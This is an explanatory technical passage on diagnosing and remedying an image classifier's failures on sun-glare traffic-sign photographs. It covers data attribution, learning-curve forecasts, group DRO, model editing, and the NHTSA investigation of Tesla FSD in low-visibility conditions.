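A low training error doesn't show that the training data is sound, because a large network can also memorise wrong labels and unreadable pictures. The engineer can instead split the training set into five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been used as the test set. Photographs whose labels differ from these predictions are worth checking by hand.

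Two people should then label a sample of sunlit training photographs without seeing the stored labels. If they agree with each other but not with the stored label, the label is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, either the labelling instructions are unclear or the sign is illegible in the photograph.

*Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani and Wang, 2021) points out that glare can leave part of an image blank. The engineer can find out how often this happens by showing people the 60 misread photographs from the development set, one frame at a time and at the size the model receives. If people cannot read 10 of the 60, about 5% of the 200 sunlit photographs are unreadable, and a model can only guess at them, however much training data it has.

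A shortcut produces lopsided errors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that favoured background textures or lighting over the object itself. In the invented case, perhaps the camera cars met the low sun mainly on one motorway, so 90% of the sunlit training photographs show speed limit signs. The model could then reduce its loss by predicting "speed limit" whenever it detects glare. It would classify sunlit speed limit signs very well and sunlit stop signs badly, and most of its wrong predictions would be "speed limit". The engineer can check for this by counting the sign types among the sunlit training photographs and among the wrong predictions.

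Carnemolla and colleagues' method looks for shortcuts without training data. A program adjusts an image generator's text prompt until the pictures strongly activate one of the classifier's outputs, and a language model describes what those pictures have in common. This could help a company that bought its classifier and never received the training set.

| Cause | Error on sunlit training photographs | Error on new sunlit photographs | Further evidence |
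|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Low | High | Error falls with more sunlit photographs |
| Wrong or inconsistent labels | High, unless the model has memorised them | High | New annotators disagree with the stored labels |
| Shortcut | Low | High only for sign types that were rare in the sun | Mistakes favour one answer |
| Missing information | High, unless the model has memorised them | High | People fail on the same photographs |

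Several causes can operate at once. A sunlit slice might well have too few photographs and a higher share of wrong labels.

### Tracing a mistake to individual training photographs

Data attribution is a more detailed way to search the training set, estimating how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines the goal as approximating how a model's performance would change if its developers left one example out of training. The company could measure this change exactly by retraining the classifier without one photograph, but repeating this for every photograph would take 80,000 training runs.

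Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. They calculate what would happen if one training photograph a counted for slightly less. For a misread photograph b and a training set of n photographs, the loss on b would change by approximately

(1/n) ∇ℓ(b) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(a)

if the engineers removed a. As before, ∇ℓ is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. H is a table that records how each slope changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Without H⁻¹, this would be much the same calculation as the earlier one for a single training step. H⁻¹ corrects for the way the other training photographs hold the weights in place. A positive result means that removing a would make b worse, so a was helpful.

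For a network with 25 million weights, H has 625 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks.

*Concept Influence* (2026) contrasts such calculations with methods that retrain the model on many subsets of the data. For example, the company could train 500 classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs, and record the score each gives to "stop" for the misread sign. A second, much simpler model then learns to predict that score from the list of photographs in the subset. This measures the effect of real retraining, but it needs hundreds of training runs. The company could reduce that number by adding and removing whole groups of photographs, such as all those from one car in one month.

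Either method gives the engineer a ranked list of photographs. If the ones that did most to push a sunlit stop sign towards "speed limit" are sunlit stop signs with the wrong label, the company has a labelling problem. If they are correctly labelled speed limit signs in glare, the model has more likely learned a shortcut. But attribution can only rank photographs that are in the training set. If that set contains almost no sunlit stop signs, the list will contain other pictures, and the engineer has to notice that sunlit stop signs are missing.

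The rankings are not always reliable. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow a training run step by step. They left an example out of one training step, continued the run otherwise unchanged, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. They scored the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

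For a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits, the standard method scored 0.015 with the largest step size and 0.526 with the smallest. The errors arose partly because the method assumes the simple training rule given earlier, while most developers now use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past slopes. Deng and colleagues corrected for this and raised the two scores to 0.090 and 0.791. With GPT-2, a small language model, the corrected method reached 0.842. The method can therefore be nearly worthless or quite good depending on the step size, which engineers choose for other reasons.

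A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it predicts the effects of removing training data almost perfectly and takes about as much compute as a training run. The sign company would need only one such calculation if it used the average loss on all 60 misread photographs. However, the method requires a training procedure in which the effects of small changes to the data vary smoothly, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that its validity depends on the training recipe.

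For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews comparisons in which a decades-old formula that ranks texts by shared words beat gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and lost on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples.

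An engineer should therefore start with a check that takes less computation, such as finding the training photographs whose embeddings are closest to that of the misread photograph and checking their labels. If attribution later identifies 500 suspicious photographs, the engineer can retrain the model without them and see whether it classifies sunlit stop signs more accurately. It would also help to retrain without 500 randomly chosen photographs for comparison, because a different random seed alone can change the results.

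### What happened when researchers added real glare

*GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on missing sunlit images. Gray and colleagues started from LISA, a widely used collection of 6,610 images of US traffic signs, none with heavy sun glare. Training on LISA therefore gives a detector no examples of signs against a low sun. Gray and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation report that attributes as many as 9,000 accidents a year to glare.

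They filmed roads around Orlando with three dashboard cameras and collected 463 videos totalling 40 hours and 25 minutes. Only 163 of the videos contained any glare. They kept only the moments when glare and a traffic sign appeared together, which left 18 minutes and 11 seconds from 33 videos, or 0.75% of the footage. They labelled every fifth frame, with at most 30 images of any one sign per clip, which gave 2,157 images of 41 types of sign. These images came from only 189 clips, so many of them show the same sign moments apart.

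They then trained seven object detectors, programs that locate and name the signs in a picture, on LISA alone, GLARE alone, or both. They scored each detector on GLARE images kept out of training, using mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least a set threshold, and the figures below are averages over ten thresholds from 50% to 95% overlap.

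| Detector | Trained on LISA (no glare) | Trained on GLARE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 10.0 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 14.9 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 19.7 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin) | 20.6 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 24.1 | 40.8 | 46.8 |
| TOOD | 31.2 | 42.6 | 49.8 |
| Average | 19.4 | 39.6 | 45.3 |

Gray and colleagues give the last average as 42.3, but the seven scores in that column average 45.3. With either figure, training on glare roughly doubled the score, and adding the ordinary images raised it a little further. The pattern was the same for every detector.

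The design probably exaggerates the benefit of glare images. Gray and colleagues built the test set mainly from five whole videos, which keeps similar frames from being split between training and test sets. But about half the sign types appear in only one video. To cover these, they added some late frames of rare signs to the test set, so earlier frames of the same video could be in the training set. Since mAP gives every sign type equal weight, a few near-duplicates of rare signs can noticeably raise the average. The detectors trained on LISA had no such advantage. They were also tested on a smaller set, limited to the sign types in both collections, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

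The GLARE training images also come from the same cameras and the same city, Orlando, as the test images. Gray and colleagues didn't test the detectors on glare-free images, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap is due to glare and how much to the shared cameras and city. The sign company could separate these effects by adding 2,000 sunlit photographs to one copy of its training set and 2,000 ordinary photographs from the same cars to another, then training a model on each. If both models improved equally on sunlit signs, the glare in the new photographs would have contributed nothing.

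A smaller experiment in the study does suggest that glare matters. Gray and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 starting from weights pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs instead of from random weights. Pretraining raised the score from 41.0 to 44.4 with GLARE and from 43.9 to 45.8 with both collections, but lowered it from 15.0 to 12.6 with LISA alone. Gray and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped the detector fit its training images more closely, which is a disadvantage if none of them contain glare.

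The choice of detector also mattered. Without any glare in its training set, TOOD scored three times as high as YOLOX. Gray and colleagues could not explain this, but a company with no sunlit photographs might get better results by trying a different detector.

### How many photographs to collect

Adding examples of a slice usually lowers its error quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A power law often describes this well:

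error = b × n⁻ᵃ

Here n is the number of training examples from the slice, and a and b are constants the engineer estimates from measurements. Each doubling of n multiplies the error by the same factor.

The earlier, weaker version of the invented classifier misread 24% of sunlit photographs. Suppose it had learned from only 200 sunlit photographs, because most of the training set dated from an overcast winter. The engineers add another 200, and the error falls to 18%. Doubling the number has multiplied the error by 0.75, so a is about 0.415. On this curve, the company would need about 1,060 sunlit photographs to reach 12%, and about 5,200 to reach 6.2%, the error rate on the other photographs.

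These forecasts are fragile, because a power law can fit any two points perfectly. The 18% means 90 mistakes on 500 development photographs, and its 95% interval runs from 14.9% to 21.6%. Ten mistakes more or fewer would change the plan completely:

| Assumption (invented data) | Photographs needed for 12% error | Photographs needed for 6.2% error |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 400 photographs is 18% | 1,060 | 5,200 |
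| It is really 16% | 650 | 2,000 |
| It is really 20% | 2,800 | 34,000 |
| It is 18%, but 5% of signs are unreadable | 1,240 | 31,000 |

The last row uses the formula error = b × n⁻ᵃ + c, where c is the error that no amount of data can remove. If 5% of the signs are unreadable, the forecast for reaching 12% error barely changes, but reaching 6.2% takes about six times as much data. If 7% were unreadable, the model would never reach 6.2%. Two measurements aren't enough to determine c, which is another reason to check whether people can read the signs in the misread photographs before paying for more. The forecast for 12% is safer to act on because it doesn't extend as far beyond the data.

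The engineer can make the curve more reliable by adding points, which come from training on random subsets of the photographs the company already has. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, train on ten subsets of different sizes and give the larger ones more weight, because results from small subsets vary more. They fit five curves this way and average them. In their experience, a slice needs at least tens of examples before a power law applies, since with fewer the model's predictions are mostly guesses.

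Tae and Whang also reduce the number of training runs. With ten slices, ten subset sizes and five updates of the curves, fitting each slice separately would take 500 runs. They instead train each model on the same percentage of every slice, which gives a point on all ten curves and reduces the total to about 50 runs. In their tests this was 11 to 12 times faster, with similar results.

### Dividing a collection budget

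Sunlit signs are unlikely to be the company's only weak slice. Distant signs and signs in snow would also benefit from more photographs, and the company has to decide how to divide its money. Slice Tuner uses the learning curves to do this. It chooses the number of new examples dᵢ for each slice i that minimises

Σ bᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + λ Σ max(0, bᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ)/A − 1)

while the total cost stays within the budget. The first sum is the predicted loss over all slices. The second adds a penalty for every slice whose loss is above the average A, and λ sets how much the company cares about such gaps. A slice with a steep curve gets more of the budget, and a slice whose curve has flattened gets little, even if its loss is high.

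Tae and Whang compared their method with buying the same number of examples for every slice. On photographs of ten types of clothing, with a budget of 3,000 more images, their method reduced the average loss only from 0.355 to 0.341. The average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss fell more, from 0.230 to 0.173. On a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, buying equally for every slice would have needed a budget 15% to 100% larger to reach the same loss. Their method still did better than equal buying when each slice started with only 30 images and the curves were very noisy, because it needs only a rough estimate of which slices will improve most.

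Examples for some slices also take longer to collect than others. When Tae and Whang paid online workers to find pictures of faces, finding a picture of a Black man took 68 seconds on average, and finding one of an Indian woman took 105 seconds. The difference would probably be much larger for traffic signs, because a car can photograph signs under cloud all day, but low sun lasts only a short time.

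Adding data to one slice can also change the loss on others. When Tae and Whang added more pictures of white men to the face data, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, whose pictures were similar. Slice Tuner therefore acquires data in batches and refits the curves after each batch.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, include the benefit of other data in the curve itself. They model the error on group g as

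σ² × n_g⁻ᵖ + τ² × n⁻q + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the size of the whole training set, and the rest are constants. If σ is large, the group needs its own examples. If τ is large, any examples will help. The constant δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

They then work out which mixture would give the lowest overall error. If all groups have the same exponent p, each group's share of the training set should be proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of cases in deployment. Suppose 10% of the signs on the road are sunlit, p is 0.415 as in the example above, and σ is the same in sun and shade. The sunlit share of the training set should then be about 17%, more than 10% because the sunlit group has fewer examples and each new one improves the model more. Even a company that cares only about total accuracy should therefore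 collect extra examples of rare conditions.

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a small pilot sample could guide a larger collection. Using 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, they fitted the curves and used them to choose the mixture for a new training set. On average, this mixture gave a lower error on the worse-performing genre than an equal split or the natural proportions did, without increasing the overall error.

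But the recommended mixture varied widely from one pilot to the next. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.0002 to 0.04 for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.00002 to 0.82 for a set of 40,000. At the larger size, a company relying on some pilots would have collected almost nothing from that genre, while a company relying on another would have drawn most of its new reviews from it. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating the result as one signal among many, especially when the new collection will be much larger than the pilot.

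For some groups, accuracy doesn't depend on how much of the training data comes from that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues retrained models on eleven mixtures of two groups, from 0% to 100% of one group, while keeping the total number of examples the same. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the new training data included any of their X-rays. On pictures of skin lesions, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10% lower if the new training data included none from that source.

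Alloula and colleagues found that the usual reasons for collecting more of a group, that it was rare in the original training data or that the model did badly on it, didn't predict whether the group would benefit. The best predictor was how far apart the two groups lay in the model's embedding. If the model already represents both groups in the same way, training on one also improves it on the other. The sign company could check whether its classifier places sunlit and ordinary stop signs in separate clusters. If it does, sunlit photographs are more likely to be worth their price.

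### Where the photographs can come from

The company can send cars out to film signs in the sun. GLARE obtained about 53 usable images per hour of footage from ordinary driving. At that rate, 5,000 more sunlit photographs would take about 94 hours, and they would show far fewer than 5,000 different signs. The company would do better to drive towards the sun in the hour after sunrise or before sunset, on many different roads, and to keep only a few frames of each sign.

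If the company has kept its old footage, searching it is cheaper. A program can use the sun's position, as described earlier, to find stretches where the car was heading into a low sun. It can also search the images for glare. Esfahani and Wang trained a network to mark the parts of an image affected by glare, using 200 pictures from the web. Their best version found about 76% of the affected area, but less than half of what it marked was glare. That is too inaccurate for automatic labelling, though it may be good enough for choosing frames for a person to check. They also note that glare looks different depending on the camera's shutter speed and exposure, so footage from an older camera may be less useful.

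Stored footage still needs labels. Active learning reduces this work by using the model to select which photographs people label, typically those on which it is least certain. Tae and Whang point out that this differs from their own problem, because active learning selects from photographs the company already has and cannot supply ones it lacks. It can also miss the most useful photographs, since a model that has learned to associate glare with speed limits may be wrong with high certainty. The annotators should therefore also label some sunlit frames chosen at random. Only random frames should go into the development set, because photographs selected for the model's uncertainty would overstate its error rate.

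Synthetic glare is the cheapest source, and its main advantage is that a program can add the same flares to all forty types of sign, so the model can't use the amount of glare to identify a sign. Gray and colleagues doubt that synthetic glare is a good substitute for natural glare and warn that models trained only on artificial distortions may do badly on the road, but they didn't test this. The rendered German signs described earlier worked almost as well for training as real photographs, so artificial images can be useful, although that result wasn't specific to glare.

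The program must not hide the sign completely. If a flare covers the number on a speed limit sign, the label still gives the number, and the model learns to guess. Editing also does not add signs, roads or cameras that the training set lacks. Synthetic pictures are therefore best as a supplement, and the company should keep measuring its progress on real photographs.

### When more data makes the model worse

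A company short of sunlit photographs might buy some from another company or combine several public collections. Research on medical data suggests that this can do harm.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four large collections, which they treated as four hospitals. They compared models trained on one hospital's images with models trained on images from two, and tested both on images from the same two hospitals. In each test, they divided the patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), which is surprising because the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test.

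They attribute it to a shortcut that appears only when the data are combined. In one collection, 6.8% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. A network that can recognise the hospital can therefore predict pneumonia more accurately without using the appearance of the lungs. Recognising the hospital was easy. Given an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the centre of an image, a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

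A model that uses this shortcut should get better at detecting disease in the hospital where it is common and worse where it is rare. Among healthy patients, the pattern should reverse. Compton and colleagues found these changes in 37 of the 47 cases. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was much rarer in the added hospital than in the original one.

The same thing could happen to the sign company. Suppose it buys 5,000 sunlit photographs from a firm that surveys motorways, and nearly all of them show speed limits. The classifier may learn to associate glare, or some faint trace of the other firm's camera, with speed limits. Its accuracy on sunlit photographs overall could then rise while its accuracy on sunlit stop signs falls. The company should buy photographs of every type of sign, in roughly the same proportions as in its other photographs, and measure the error on sunlit stop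 signs separately.

Balancing the data after adding a second hospital's X-rays is a partial remedy. Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing did better than the unbalanced data in 45, but better than the single hospital's data in only 33. Balancing made performance worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded images.

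Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied how to choose between sources of data. They predicted deaths in intensive care at twelve US hospitals, using 1,500 patient stays from each for training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. To measure how similar two hospitals were, they trained a simple classifier to tell their patients apart, and considered the hospitals less similar the more easily it did so.

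| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

Adding patients from dissimilar hospitals made the training set larger but less like the patients the model had to assess, and in this case the mismatch hurt the model more than the extra data helped. Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in images of skin lesions. Of their 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

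These effects are small, and they depend on the model. Shen and colleagues obtained the figures in the table with logistic regression. When they used a neural network for another hospital, adding even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly. Similarity also predicted the change in performance only modestly, with a correlation of −0.30 between their measure of difference and that change. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals improved the overall result but reduced accuracy on the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%, although Shen and colleagues suspect this group was too small for a reliable figure.

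The sign company can run the same test before it buys the supplier's photographs. An engineer trains a small classifier to distinguish them from the company's own, using only pictures taken under cloud so that the classifier can't rely on glare. If it succeeds easily, the two collections differ in some way that the sign classifier could also learn. The engineer should then compare the mix of sign types in the two collections especially carefully, and add a small batch to the training data before paying for the rest.

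## Remedies other than more training data

Training on photographs of glare improved every detector in the GLARE experiments, but such photographs take a long time to collect, and they can't teach a model to read lettering that the camera never recorded. Although a model learns its behaviour from data, the sign company can correct failures in other ways. It can change its camera, add a second source of information, train differently on the photographs it has, alter the weights directly, or stop relying on the model when the sun is low. It still needs sunlit photographs to check whether these changes work, but far fewer than it would need for training.

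### Changing what the camera records

If the exposure test showed that the classifier correctly classifies darker pictures of the same signs, the camera is the obvious place to start. A shorter exposure keeps the bright patches of a sign below the sensor's maximum value but loses detail in the shadows. Some cameras therefore take a short and a long exposure in quick succession and combine them. The car moves between the two exposures, so edges can blur or double.

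The company could also make every second frame two stops darker, so that at least some frames of each sign might be readable. The software would then have to choose between conflicting answers, and the most confident one isn't always the best, as Yuan and colleagues' rephotographed prints showed.

Changing the exposure can't restore contrast lost to light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen. Suppose the red paint sends 10 units of light to the sensor and the white lettering sends 50, a ratio of 5 to 1. Scattered sunlight adds 200 units to both, which makes them 210 and 250, or about 1.2 to 1. Halving the exposure halves both numbers and leaves the ratio unchanged. A lens hood, a better lens coating or a clean windscreen would reduce the scattered light.

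The company can send out a new exposure setting as a software update, but it would have to fit a new lens to every car. Either change also affects pictures taken in shade. Because the classifier learned from the old camera's pictures, the company has to measure whether it still classifies 98% of ordinary photographs correctly, and may still need to retrain the model.

### Adding a second sensor

Radar measures the distance and speed of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, and sunlight doesn't disturb it. It would help a car that fails to detect a lorry against a bright sky, as in the Tesla crash described at the beginning. It wouldn't help the sign classifier, because radar can detect a metal plate but can't read the paint on it. The company's best second source is probably a map that lists the signs along each road. A map works in any light, but it may be out of date, and it won't include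 temporary speed limits at new roadworks.

Two sensors will sometimes disagree, so the software needs a rule for deciding which to trust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued against radar because of this problem. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, so cameras are safer without it. He conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that it did exist and is now common.

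The software can handle disagreements better if it can tell when a sensor is unreliable. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) describes a way to do this for an indoor robot with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Reflections from polished floors left some measurements missing, or produced very wrong distances that the robot's map recorded as obstacles. A small network with about 62,000 weights scores each point's reliability from 0 to 1. The robot ignores points below 0.3 and lets the others affect the map in proportion to their scores.

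| Depth readings under severe glare | All readings | Readings the robot accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 45.2% | 5.4% |
| Wildly wrong | 27.6% | 3.1% |
| Typical error | 0.84 m | 0.08 m |

Without glare, the filter changed almost nothing. The network needed about 21,600 training frames, but a program labelled them by comparing views from different positions. This works because a real wall stays in place as the robot moves, while a reflection drifts. The sign company could label its photographs in a similar way, by comparing each reading with readings of the same sign on other days.

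The figures cover only the readings the robot kept, and discarding bad readings is bound to make the rest look better. The filter also suits a robot whose main problem is phantom obstacles, but a car that ignores whatever lies behind the glare may drive into something real.

### Making the sunlit photographs count for more

Changes to the hardware won't help if the model has learned a shortcut, such as predicting "speed limit" whenever it detects glare. A cheaper remedy is to retrain the model on the same photographs and give the sunlit ones more weight.

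Suppose the classifier's average loss is 1.2 on sunlit photographs and 0.1 on the others. Sunlit photographs are 2% of the training set, so the overall average is 0.122. A change to the weights that lowers the sunlit loss to 0.9 but raises the loss on the others to 0.11 would increase the overall average to about 0.126, so ordinary training would move away from it.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, would accept that change, because it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

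minimise over w: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(aᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g photographs in group g, and w again stands for the model's weights. In practice, the program gives each group a share q_g of the total weight and updates it after every batch:

q_g ← q_g × exp(s × loss of group g), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

The step size s is normally small. If s were 1 and the shares started equal, the sunlit group's share would rise from 50% to 75% in one update. As the sunlit loss falls, the shares shift more slowly, and another group may become the worst.

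*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network had to decide whether a person's hair was blond. Of the roughly 163,000 training photographs, only 1,387 showed blond men, so the network could use being male as a shortcut for predicting "not blond".

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
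|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, with the same penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Group DRO alone achieved nothing because the network was large enough to memorise all its training photographs, including those of blond men. The training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. The penalty prevented memorisation. The invented classifier may well have the same problem, with an error of 1% on the sunlit photographs it trained on and 30% on new ones. If so, only giving the sunlit photographs more weight would probably change little.

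In the table, group DRO with the penalty has an average accuracy 1.3 points lower than ordinary training. If the sign classifier lost that much on its 9,800 ordinary photographs, it would make about 127 more mistakes there, more than twice the 60 it makes in the sun. Misreadings in the sun persist from frame to frame, and if that makes them more dangerous, the company might still accept the extra mistakes.

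Reweighting also requires usable examples in the training set. If the set contains no stop signs in glare, there are no such examples to give more weight. If many sunlit photographs are mislabelled or unreadable, the loss on that group stays high, and the program keeps increasing the weight of pictures from which the model can learn nothing useful.

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that discarding examples until all groups were the same size was competitive with more elaborate methods. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set matched or beat the best methods on standard shortcut tests. This suggests that the earlier layers often represent the right features already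 and that the last layer gives them too little weight. In a ResNet-50 with forty outputs, the last layer has about 82,000 of the 25 million weights, so the company could try this in minutes.

### Rewriting a prediction rule

Editing the weights directly is the best test of whether a learned failure can be repaired without new data. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted a technique for editing image generators to classifiers in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. Their method needs as little as one example.

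One remedy is to edit a layer of the network directly, treating it as a kind of lookup table. At each position in the picture, the layer receives a list of numbers k, called the key, and multiplies it by a grid of weights W to produce another list v, called the value. To make a network recognise a snowy road as a road, an engineer takes a photograph of a vehicle on asphalt and pastes snow over the road in a copy. The engineer then records the keys that the snow produces in the copy and the values that the asphalt produces at the same positions in the original. The edit should make the layer turn the snow's keys into the asphalt's values and leave everything else unchanged.

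The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the snow's keys, and C is a table of how much the keys from ordinary pictures vary in each direction and how they vary together. A program chooses the list of numbers Λ to bring the new values as close as possible to the asphalt's. For any key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹d)ᵀk, which is small for keys that resemble those from ordinary pictures.

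A case with only two numbers per key shows why. Suppose ordinary keys vary a lot in the first number and little in the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The snow's direction d is (1, 1), so C⁻¹d is (0.01, 1). The multiplier is then 1.01 for a snow key of (1, 1) and 0.01 for an ordinary key of (1, 0), so the edit affects the ordinary picture about 1% as much. Nearly every weight in the layer may still change slightly.

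Santurkar and colleagues used a single picture of a police van on artificial snow to edit VGG16, an image classifier. The edited model made fewer mistakes on real photographs of other vehicles in snow. They also edited CLIP, which tended to label household objects "iPod" if they had a piece of paper with that word stuck to them. Making the network treat the word as blank paper largely removed the problem.

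A larger test used artificial changes, such as giving wheels a wooden texture. Editing the model with three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Ordinary training on the same three examples corrected the errors in that class but often increased errors in the others. These results count against the claim that only more training data can repair a learned failure, since editing used only three altered images.

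Whether the method would work for glare depends on how glare causes the error. Snow covers the road but leaves the vehicle visible, so the network can ignore the snow and still recognise the vehicle. Glare across a sign may cover the lettering. If an engineer mapped "glare" to "the face of a stop sign", the model would classify every patch of glare as a stop sign. But if the sign is legible and the model treats the glare around it as evidence for "speed limit", the company could map glare to plain sky, much as Santurkar and colleagues mapped the word to blank paper.

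Later work found that editing can have side effects that don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at Your Own Risk*, tested edited image models on changed and degraded pictures. Editing tended to make the models less robust in general, and how much depended on the editing method and the layer. Moving the weights only part of the way from their old values to the new ones could reduce the damage, but it also weakened the edit.

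Editing one layer many times is riskier still. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) changed one fact after another in language models, using methods that rest on much the same formula. The models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly. Choosing the right layer is also hard. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Editing therefore makes sense as a stopgap for one well-understood error, but not as the regular remedy for a company that expects to find a new failing slice every month.

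### Declining to answer and handing over

If none of these remedies makes the classifier reliable in glare, the company can try to detect the glare and withhold the classifier's output. This can make the car safer, though it doesn't repair the model.

A glare detector that flags 90% of sunlit photographs and 1% of the others would flag 180 sunlit and 98 ordinary photographs among the 10,000 in the development set. Withholding the classifier's answers on those 278 would prevent about 56 misreadings but discard about 222 correct readings. A stricter threshold would discard fewer correct readings but let more misreadings through. As with CLIP's tags, the calculation holds only if the classifier is wrong as often on the sunlit photographs the detector misses as on those it flags.

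The company could instead use the classifier's own confidence, and withhold any answer whose probability is below a threshold. This needs no second model, but it may fail in the cases where the company needs it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that withholding low-confidence answers usually raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining answers fell, because the models were confidently wrong. A classifier that treats glare as evidence of a speed-limit sign would probably be confidently wrong in the same way.

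Withholding an answer helps only if somebody else can take over in time. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres a second. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the warning has to come about 145 metres before the danger. A detector that triggers only once the image is washed out may warn the driver too late.

Low sun, unlike a dust cloud or a sudden bank of fog, is predictable because the car can calculate the sun's position. Without analysing any images, the car could warn the driver a minute before a bend turns it towards the sun, or block the system from switching on for that stretch. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. Removing low sun from that domain is the most reliable remedy, provided the software enforces the limit. It is also the remedy customers will like least, since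 many of them drive to work facing the sunrise.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Several of these remedies come up in a US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened the investigation on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. At the time, the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

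On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, defines it as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in such conditions. The agency therefore alleges that the software failed to detect when the camera couldn't see through glare, not that the camera should have been able to.

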